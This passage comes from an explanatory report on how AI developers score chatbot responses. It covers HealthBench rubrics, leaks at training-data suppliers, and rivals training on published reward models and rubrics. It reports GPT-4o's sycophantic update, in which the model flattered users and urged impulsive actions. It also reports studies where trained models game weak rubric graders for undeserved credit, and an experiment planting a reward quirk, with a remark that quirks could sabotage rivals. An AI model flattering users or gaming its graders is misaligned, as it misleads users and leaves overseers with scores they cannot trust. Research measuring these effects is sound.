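| Same as the previous response, but also recommends a supplement | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.10 |
| Recommends a supplement in technical language and says nothing else useful | −8 | −0.40 |

This rubric favours urgency over thoroughness. The second response is longer, kinder and better informed than the first, but it leaves out the instruction that might save the father's life, and even full marks on every other criterion can't make up for that. A developer that cared most about keeping users in conversation would have assigned the points differently.

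How these scores are averaged also affects what a test rewards. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench's official method averages the conversation scores and then raises a negative average to zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model gives the best response above to one user and the worst to another, the official method yields 0.175 and the alternative yields 0.375. The second method therefore penalizes dangerous advice much less, even with the same rubric and points.

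A criterion's points can also mislead, because their effect on the score depends on the rubric's total. A 5-point criterion changes the score by 0.25 when the rubric has 20 positive points, but by only 0.1 when it has 50. Every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has, so the mix of conversations matters as much as the points. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking more context from the user, global health and tasks with health data. A theme with twice as many conversations has roughly twice the influence on the result.

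OpenAI chose HealthBench's themes and format, so the benchmark is reasonable evidence that the company sees health as an important use of its models and wants them to engage with medical questions. This differs from Surge AI's leaked document, under which chatbots could never give medical advice. But the criteria largely reflect physicians' judgement, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so the mix may not match what ChatGPT's users ask. HealthBench is also a test, and its release doesn't show that OpenAI trains its models on these criteria or gives them the same weight in training.

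### How a new reward signal made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what can happen when a developer changes its mix of scorers. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version became much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

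OpenAI explained that it scores responses with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory and included fresher data.

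Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a user plans to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one. If the developer adds only the thumbs signal, which favours the flattering reply by 0.6, the candid reply still scores 0.4 higher. The result is the same if the developer makes only a second change that also favours flattery by 0.6. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, and reinforcement learning makes it more common. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, but tests of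 one change at a time would miss this kind of problem.

The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so someone who had read only OpenAI's published principles would not have expected the update to make the model more sycophantic. The incident shows that even a clear written rule may have little effect if other rewards favor the behavior it discourages. OpenAI had every weight and rubric and still didn't foresee the result, so an outsider with a few leaked criteria has little chance of doing better.

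The account of the launch decision reveals more about OpenAI's priorities than the list of signals does. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

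The disclosure doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted flattery because flattered users come back. The company says a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, which is a plausible reason to train on it. A few days earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback, and had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. User satisfaction therefore remained a central goal, but measured over a longer period.

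Outsiders still don't know what the primary reward signal is, how much weight the thumbs signal had, or how much each change contributed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs data in earlier training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood the update to be the first time the company had added a reward based on this data and who considers any use of it risky. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback as part of how it teaches its models to apply their principles, so the data may have entered earlier training in some other form.

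### Scale AI's open documents

OpenAI explained its reward signals only after a public failure. Outsiders have learned more about routine quality work from suppliers that exposed their clients' documents.

In June 2025 Business Insider found 85 Google Docs about Scale AI's projects for Google, Meta and xAI that anyone with the link could open. It reported that Google's instruction manuals described problems the company saw in Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, including trouble with complex questions. The documents also showed that Google had used ChatGPT to try to improve Bard. For xAI, they described a project to make its model better at conversation, with hundreds of prompts on subjects including plumbing and a zombie apocalypse. Meta's files included links to recordings of good and bad speech. Scale restricted access to the documents and told Business Insider that it was investigating.

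These documents are strong evidence of what the clients were working on, since the clients were paying for the work. They are also good evidence of weaknesses, because a manual that tells contractors how to correct a fault has no public relations purpose and so is likely to be more candid than a product announcement. The recordings for Meta would convey the tone it wanted better than a written criterion such as "expressive".

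Some of the documents were out of date, though. Google dropped the Bard name in February 2024, so the manuals that use it describe problems the product had more than a year before Business Insider's report. The files also covered only work that clients had sent to Scale. A company might do its most sensitive training in-house or split it among several suppliers, so a subject's absence from the files is not evidence that the company neglected it. It is unclear whether any competitor found the documents before the journalists did.

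### The Mercor breach

Mercor, another supplier of training data, is a more serious case because hackers broke in. Its business shows why rubrics have become valuable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that software can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to write criteria that define good work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

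In late March 2026, hackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. WIRED then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic made no public comment, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

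Much of what the public knows about the stolen data comes from the hackers and from court filings. These sources describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor had not confirmed the claim that the hackers took more than 4 terabytes.

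The Next Web writes that the breach may also have exposed clients' data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. The categories above account for all of the claimed 4 terabytes, and none is labelled as client instructions. This is weak evidence that the instructions weren't exposed, because thousands of text rubrics would fit in a tiny fraction of the space of one interview video and could have been in the database or embedded in the source code.

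Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* concludes that the theft very likely exposed clients' sensitive information. It cites a sample reviewed by TechCrunch, which included material referring to Slack data and videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The videos may be harmless to clients, because Mercor screens applicants with an AI interviewer. The Slack material is more worrying, because 凤凰网 reports that Mercor ran a project through a Slack channel with hundreds of workers, where instructions might well appear.

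PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on at least seven class actions, which allege that the exposed material included screenshots of workers' computers. Screenshots taken during grading could show the rubric. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. By then, a Meta spokesperson had confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating.

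WIRED cautioned that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor. Neither The Next Web nor TechRepublic identified a specific client document among the stolen files. The reaction of Mercor's customers is mixed evidence. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July 2026, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) says the breach cost Mercor the account.

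But Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. 茄子 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main customers. In November, PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach. The other labs may have found that little of their material had leaked, or decided they couldn't do without Mercor's experts.

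Stolen rubrics may not be worth much, because a rival can buy similar ones. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies, including Mercor and Surge AI, sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI labs. Some of it is simulated workplaces where a model can practise a task, and these may come with a grading rubric. For a simulated version of PowerPoint, for example, the supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write criteria for a good slide deck.

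A slide rubric of this kind contains general professional knowledge, whereas a lab's instructions for its own chatbot describe that product's faults and the personality its developer wants. No supplier should sell those instructions, and Mercor's competitors have questioned whether the two stay separate. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest in the accusation. The dispute is likely to continue, because Mercor wants more clients in Asia, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

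### How much did a rubric count in training?

The contractors who write rubrics often know less about a project than a leak would suggest. 凤凰网 describes Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed detailed criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Managers referred only to "the client" and didn't explain what the work was for. The project paused two days after Katya started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

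If her rubrics had leaked, a journalist might reasonably have concluded that some AI company was investing heavily in the subject of the rubrics. That would have been true for a while. But the client may have used all, some or none of them, and a reader couldn't have told which from the text alone.

Katya's next job was to judge real conversations between users and a chatbot, including how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising English. Anyone who saw this material could infer that the client had users in those countries and cared about tone, but not whether the judgements would become a training reward or a report on the chatbot's performance.

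A developer may use a rubric in training without using it to produce rewards. Moonshot generated practice tasks for K2 with more than 20,000 simulated software tools and over 3,000 real ones, and gave each task a rubric that defined success. A language model checked K2's practice runs against the rubrics, and Moonshot discarded the runs that failed. K2 then learned by imitating the rest, so in this stage Moonshot used the rubrics to select training examples and not as rewards for reinforcement learning.

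Spending on grading is a somewhat better guide to a developer's priorities than the wording of its rubrics. A client that pays hundreds of professionals for hours of work per question presumably considers the subject important, whereas a strict sentence in a manual costs nothing to write. Still, a large budget may mean only that a task is hard to grade, and a small one doesn't show that a signal is unimportant. OpenAI's users gave their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and the signal built on them may have helped change GPT-4o's personality in a single update.

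## Can a rival train its own model on a published scorer?

Researchers have trained language models on other groups' reward models and rubrics many times, and the trained models often do much better on tests of chat or medical advice. A rival's main difficulty is working out when to stop training, before the model over-optimises for the score.

### Three ways to use a reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the quickest way for a rival to use a published reward model. The rival's model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This involves no training, so the rival can start on the day it downloads the weights. But its model must generate all n responses every time someone asks a question, including the 15 that are discarded when n is 16.

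Relabelling replaces that recurring cost with a single training run. The rival's model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks a better one and a worse one, and the rival trains its model on the resulting pairs with a method such as DPO. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a similar training method, shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters on data labelled by an open reward model called PairRM. It scored 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The score rose to 53.7 when they switched to ArmoRM, another open reward model, and they credit the improvement mainly to the better labels.

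In reinforcement learning, the rival's model keeps adjusting to the scores of its latest responses. This usually changes the model the most of the three methods and is the hardest to set up.

| Use | What the rival does with the scores | What the rival still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Shows the user the top response | A model that already writes some good answers, and computing power for n answers to every question |
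| Relabelling | Builds preference pairs and trains on them once | Prompts, several responses to each, and an ordinary training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts its model after every batch | Prompts, a base model, computing power to run both models together, and time to tune the process |

In all three cases the rival avoids paying people to compare responses and training a reward model of its own.

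### How far a rival can push the score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who worked at OpenAI, measured how true quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect scorer. Having people judge quality at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. For a rival, the small model corresponds to the scorer it has downloaded, and the gold model to what its users want.

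Two formulas fitted the results, with d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point:

best-of-n: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

True quality starts at zero for the unoptimised model. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The researchers fitted both coefficients to their data. This β is unrelated to the β in the training objective.

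For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all the responses the model might write and giving each a position u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Without selection, a response is equally likely to come from any position. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the very best responses become n times as likely and most of the others become much less likely. The formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses picked.

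The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| n | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.66 |

With these values, true quality peaks at an n of about 43. Generating 64 responses instead of 16 takes four times as much compute and adds only 0.03 to true quality. Going to 1,024 loses about a fifth of the gain, although the downloaded reward model's score would have risen at every step. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

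Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the two methods' KL divergences aren't comparable. At the same reward model score, best-of-n had higher true quality early on, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Part of the loss comes from noise. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, and the two have equal variance. Choosing responses with high scores then selects equally for quality and for errors that raise the score, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. This noise slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to drift. As the trained model changes, it writes responses unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model's scores no longer track quality. If longer answers were usually better in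 that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

Some of their other findings would help a rival plan its training. Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

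Using the scorer to relabel data doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

More recent work explains how the amount of preference data affects the peak, which Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment at a larger scale. Their gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

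√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. While K is the smaller number, pushing harder brings more quality. Once K passes log M, the limit is how much the reward model learned from its data, and further pushing risks over-optimisation. A developer that publishes the number of comparisons alongside a reward model is therefore also giving rivals a rough idea of how hard they can push it.

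Because of the logarithm, extra data soon brings small returns. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 11%. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, the larger set would cost at least $300,000 and the smaller one at least $30,000. A published reward model therefore saves a rival a significant sum, but a well-funded rival could get most of the benefit by collecting a modest data set itself, provided its raters were equally good.

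The formula fitted the smallest model's results very well, but a plain logarithm fitted them almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that one fixed model had already written. They didn't train a model against the scores, and they used no human preferences. The overall pattern is probably sound, but a rival couldn't rely on it to find the exact stopping point.

### Training on Skywork's reward model

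In the clearest recent case of one group training on another's reward model, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) at Princeton used the first version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model to train small Llama and Qwen models that reason at length before answering. Their paper, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used 7,560 prompts from real chatbot conversations with eight responses to each, so the reward model scored about 60,000 responses over 120 training steps.

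Before this, the models needed to learn the format, so the researchers trained them to imitate answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to about 6,000 other prompts. The table shows the average of three chat tests before and after reinforcement learning. One test is scored from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | After the warm start | After training on Skywork's reward model |
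|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat model | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base model | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat model | 21.1 | 39.2 |

The warm start had already raised the Llama chat model's score from 10.1, so some of the gain came from Gemini's answers, but most came from the reward model. The final version scored 50.4 on WildBench, one of the tests, compared with 46.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, though GPT-4o remained ahead on another. Both models are now old.

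Language models judged all three tests, and a reward model might simply teach a model to please such judges. The researchers therefore ranked answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them. One of their 8-billion-parameter models beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model 60% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests the improvement wasn't only an artefact of automated judging.

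A rival has to supply the prompts, and the choice of prompts made a large difference. With the same reward model and Llama base model, prompts from real conversations produced a chat average of 35.4, while a random sample from a broader training mix, with many mathematics problems and attempts to trick the model, produced 25.5. The conversation prompts were also public.

The trained models also picked up the reward model's weaknesses. On IFEval, which tests simple constraints such as avoiding commas, the Llama chat model fell from 72.3 after the warm start to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response obeys such constraints. The models trained from the Llama base model wrote about 170 more words per answer, and they more often praised their own work and ended by offering further help.

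Training can quickly exploit a flaw in a reward. In one experiment, researchers deliberately added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The share of responses with the word rose from 1% to 96% within 70 steps in the model that reasons before answering, and from 3% to 95% within 100 steps in the one that doesn't. A company could presumably sabotage its rivals by training a similar quirk into a reward model before publishing it. A rival that checked only average scores might not notice until its own model had changed.

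### Training on published rubrics

A published rubric set usually includes the prompts, so a rival needs to supply less than it would with a reward model. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single machine with eight H100 chips. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded them.

One experiment used HealthBench, which OpenAI had published as a test about two months earlier. The researchers trained on 3,500 of its conversations and kept 1,000 others for evaluation.

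| What the Qwen model learned from | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The rubrics by OpenAI's physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

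OpenAI released its physician-written rubrics to evaluate models, but they also worked well as training rewards. Rubrics written by a language model worked just as well when the model had a good reference answer to work from. For a rival, the expertise in those answers was at least as useful as the physicians' criteria.

The points mattered little. In a related experiment with rubrics written by a language model, the trained model scored 37.2% with labels such as "essential" and "optional", which set how much each criterion counted, and 38.8% without them. In the best method in the main comparison, the grader read the rubric and gave the response a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. A developer that publishes its criteria but keeps the weights private therefore hides some of its priorities without making the rubric much less useful for training.

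Other groups have also used HealthBench as training data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on 4,000 of its 5,000 conversations and tested on the rest. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained also acted as the grader, so no separate grader model was needed. *RubricsTree* (2026) took patients' questions from the part of HealthBench on which physicians agreed most strongly.

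Training on a test makes it less useful for comparing models. A model trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations may do well on the other 1,000 partly because it has learned what HealthBench's physicians look for in an answer. Some researchers take precautions. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) used the rubrics from 4,000 conversations to help write its own and kept the hardest 1,000 for testing its model. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports separate results for test sets that overlap with the training data and those that don't. A published HealthBench score means little unless the developer explains which conversations its model was trained on.

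A rubric can also help a rival who doesn't use it to compute rewards. In *OPD Before RL*, a teacher model saw each prompt's rubric before answering, and a smaller model learned either to imitate the teacher's answers or to match the teacher's choices while writing its own answers. Showing the teacher the rubric improved the smaller model in both cases. Matching the teacher's choices was still less effective than reinforcement learning against the rubric, and the researchers recommend it as a first stage before reinforcement learning.

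A rival may not need the original rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that models trained on a reusable set of criteria, with the relevant ones selected for each question, did about as well as models trained on HealthBench's own question-by-question rubrics. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained on simulated consultations, with some rubrics written in advance and others generated during training. Its score on the hardest HealthBench conversations rose from 22.95 to 41.87 when it answered without reasoning first. Training had several stages, so the rubrics may account for only part of the gain.

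### When the model satisfies the rubric but gets worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed up the Scale AI work by examining how much of such gains is real. The team trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics from *RubricHub* (2026), a large public collection written by language models. *RubricHub* had reported that switching to its rubrics from other open ones raised a model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

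Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, agreed on 92%. At regular intervals during training, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

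| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, share of new credits rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science questions, share of new credits rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

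By the end of training with the weaker grader, the model was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. About a third of the grader's errors came from giving credit to responses that met only some parts of a criterion. For instance, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, a response that gives only the dose might still pass.

These findings cast some doubt on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both in training and in its main comparison of models. If the trained model had learned to fool that grader, the comparison would have counted some of its tricks as improvements. The model's scores also rose on multiple-choice science questions, where such tricks are less likely to work, so the gains weren't all illusory.

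A better grader only partly solved the problem. The panel compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one. Its members favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

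The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Experts can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it might go wrong, and a model trained on such a list learns to mention everything. HealthBench puts less of its weight on inclusion, 76.1%, but the same pattern appeared there. RubricHub found that models scored higher on HealthBench when it dropped the penalties from its rubrics, which may reflect how HealthBench scores answers more than how good the answers are.

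The judges were language models and may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. Still, a rival that copied these rubrics and looked only at the rubric score would think its model was improving when users might disagree.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that could help such a rival decide when to stop training without paying for stronger judges. The measure is how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. It stopped increasing at about the same point as the panel's scores, within 100 training steps.

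### Drift, mismatch and ageing

The original developer can keep correcting its scorer. It can collect new comparisons of its latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and continue, while a rival with a downloaded copy is stuck with the old one. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds with a fresh reward model for each, true quality rises by an extra

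β · d · log k

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 5, one long round of reinforcement learning gives a quality of about 2.6, and two shorter rounds give about 3.6. The formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and the researchers expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Still, the result suggests that much of a scorer's value comes from the developer's ability to replace it, which a rival doesn't gain when the scorer is published.

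The effect of a mismatch between the scorer and the rival's model is harder to assess. Malik and colleagues found that results fell sharply when a reward model came from a different starting point than the model it trained. The Princeton results are less discouraging. Skywork's reward model, which descends from Llama, raised the Llama models' chat averages by about 24 points and the Qwen models' by 16 to 18. Qwen's smaller but still substantial gain is consistent with a mismatch, but Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for these tests, leaving less room for improvement.

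Reward models also become outdated. The *SimPO* researchers got good results with ArmoRM in 2024. When Bhaskar and colleagues used it in place of Skywork's reward model in 2025, the Llama base model's average chat score rose only from 11.5 to 14.8. Skywork's second version raised it to 39.0. Liu and colleagues report that this version beat all earlier open reward models on average across seven benchmarks. The two ArmoRM results come from different training methods and starting models, so age isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. Training with the newer reward model also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 61.1 to 47.7.

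A rival that already has a strong model probably has less to gain. In the OpenAI experiments, a 6-billion-parameter model improved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one when both trained against the same reward model. The Princeton and Scale AI experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they are mainly evidence that published scorers help small developers catch up. Those developers may not be able to run the most capable scorers. Running NVIDIA's Ultra reward model takes at least twice as many H100 chips as Gunjal and colleagues used for a training run.

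## If the trained model is public, does a secret reward model stay secret?

Many developers publish a chat model's weights but keep the scorer that trained it private. If the base model is public too, an outsider can still estimate the scorer's rewards. They can calculate how much training raised or lowered the probability of any response, then use the formula for the ideal trained model to convert that change into a reward. The result has an unknown scale and combines everything the developer rewarded, so it shows which answers training favoured more clearly than it shows the rules behind them.

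Some companies sell access to a chatbot without publishing its weights, so outsiders can do this calculation only for the shortest answers. A rival can still ask the chatbot to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek did this with Claude.

### Reading a reward from two models

In the formula for the ideal trained model, each response's probability is base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x). Dividing by base(y | x), taking logarithms and solving for r gives

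r(x, y) = c(x) + (1/β) · log(trained(y | x) / base(y | x))

This is the implicit reward, where c(x) equals log Z(x)/β and is the same for every response to a given prompt. Christian and colleagues write β where this formula has 1/β, which fits the other convention for β but not the objective in their own paper. The slip affects only the scale of the scores, which an outsider can't determine anyway.

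Suppose a prompt asks for the greatest thing ever and the models have only three possible answers. The example below uses invented probabilities and sets c(x) to zero.

| Answer | Base model | Trained model | Ratio | Reward if β = 1 | Reward if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Freedom | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Money | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.69 |

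"Love" is still the trained model's most common answer, but training more than doubled the probability of "Freedom", which has the highest reward. Someone with only the trained model would probably guess that the scorer preferred "Love".

Both reward columns fit the two models equally well. With β at 1, "Freedom" leads "Love" by 0.99, and the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would choose it about 73% of the time. With β at 2, the lead is 0.50 and raters would choose it about 62% of the time. The zero point is arbitrary too, as it is for any reward model. The probabilities determine the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps, but not how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. Anyone who knew the true scores of two responses with different rewards could work out β, but a developer with a secret reward model has no reason to supply them.

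The same method works for longer answers. A language model generates one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who can run both models can therefore score an essay as exactly as a single word.

The main difficulty is knowing what the score represents. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, the formula gives a reward for any pair of models, whether or not anyone used a reward model to turn one into the other. The implicit reward reflects everything that happened between the two versions, including imitation of written demonstrations, rule-based rewards and any failure of training to reach its ideal solution.

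The reward inferred from a trained model is only a total. A response that gained 2 points for helpfulness and lost 1.5 for breaking a safety rule has the same total as one that gained 0.5 and broke no rule. An outsider with GPT-4o's weights from before and after the April 2025 update could have detected the increase in flattery, but couldn't have worked out how much of it came from the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

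### Which words did training favour?

Raw log-ratios produce strange rankings because they ignore how rare a response is. If the base model writes a garbled fragment once in a trillion answers and the trained model writes it once in a billion, the fragment's log-ratio is 6.9, far above the 0.81 for "Freedom", although no user is ever likely to see it.

Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

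weighted score = ½ · (base + trained) · log(trained / base)

In the invented example, "Freedom" now scores 0.26, "Love" −0.10 and "Money" −0.17, while the garbled fragment scores about 0.000000003.

To check the method, the researchers deliberately changed a model's values. They took ten words from a psychological dictionary's list for respect for authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model to answer questions about the best thing in the world with those words. The training set had 360 pairs of a question and a one-word answer. On nine question wordings that the researchers had left out of training, the tuned model always answered with one of the ten words.

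The researchers then compared the original and tuned models using eight candidate formulas and counted how many of the ten words each formula placed in its top ten. Four formulas, including the weighted score, placed all ten there when the test questions used the same chat formatting as the training. Without that formatting, the weighted score and one other formula did equally well. The researchers chose the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. Of the dictionary's ten word lists, only the one they had manipulated received a nonzero score.

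This was an easy test. The researchers trained the model on ten words for 50 passes through the data, by imitation and without a reward model. The result shows that the weighted score can detect a large, deliberate change in values, but it is weaker evidence that the score could recover the many small preferences of a commercial reward model.

The weighted score is also close to zero for any response that both language models almost never write, however low the developer's reward model rates it. A search of the reward model's own scores can find the slurs it ranks lowest, but the weighted score would probably miss them if the base model rarely wrote slurs in answer to the same question. Outsiders who want to know what a developer prohibits would therefore learn less from the two language models than from the reward model.

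Christian and colleagues also applied the score to Gemma and Llama, treating Llama as if it were Gemma trained against a reward. Among roughly 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. Across 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

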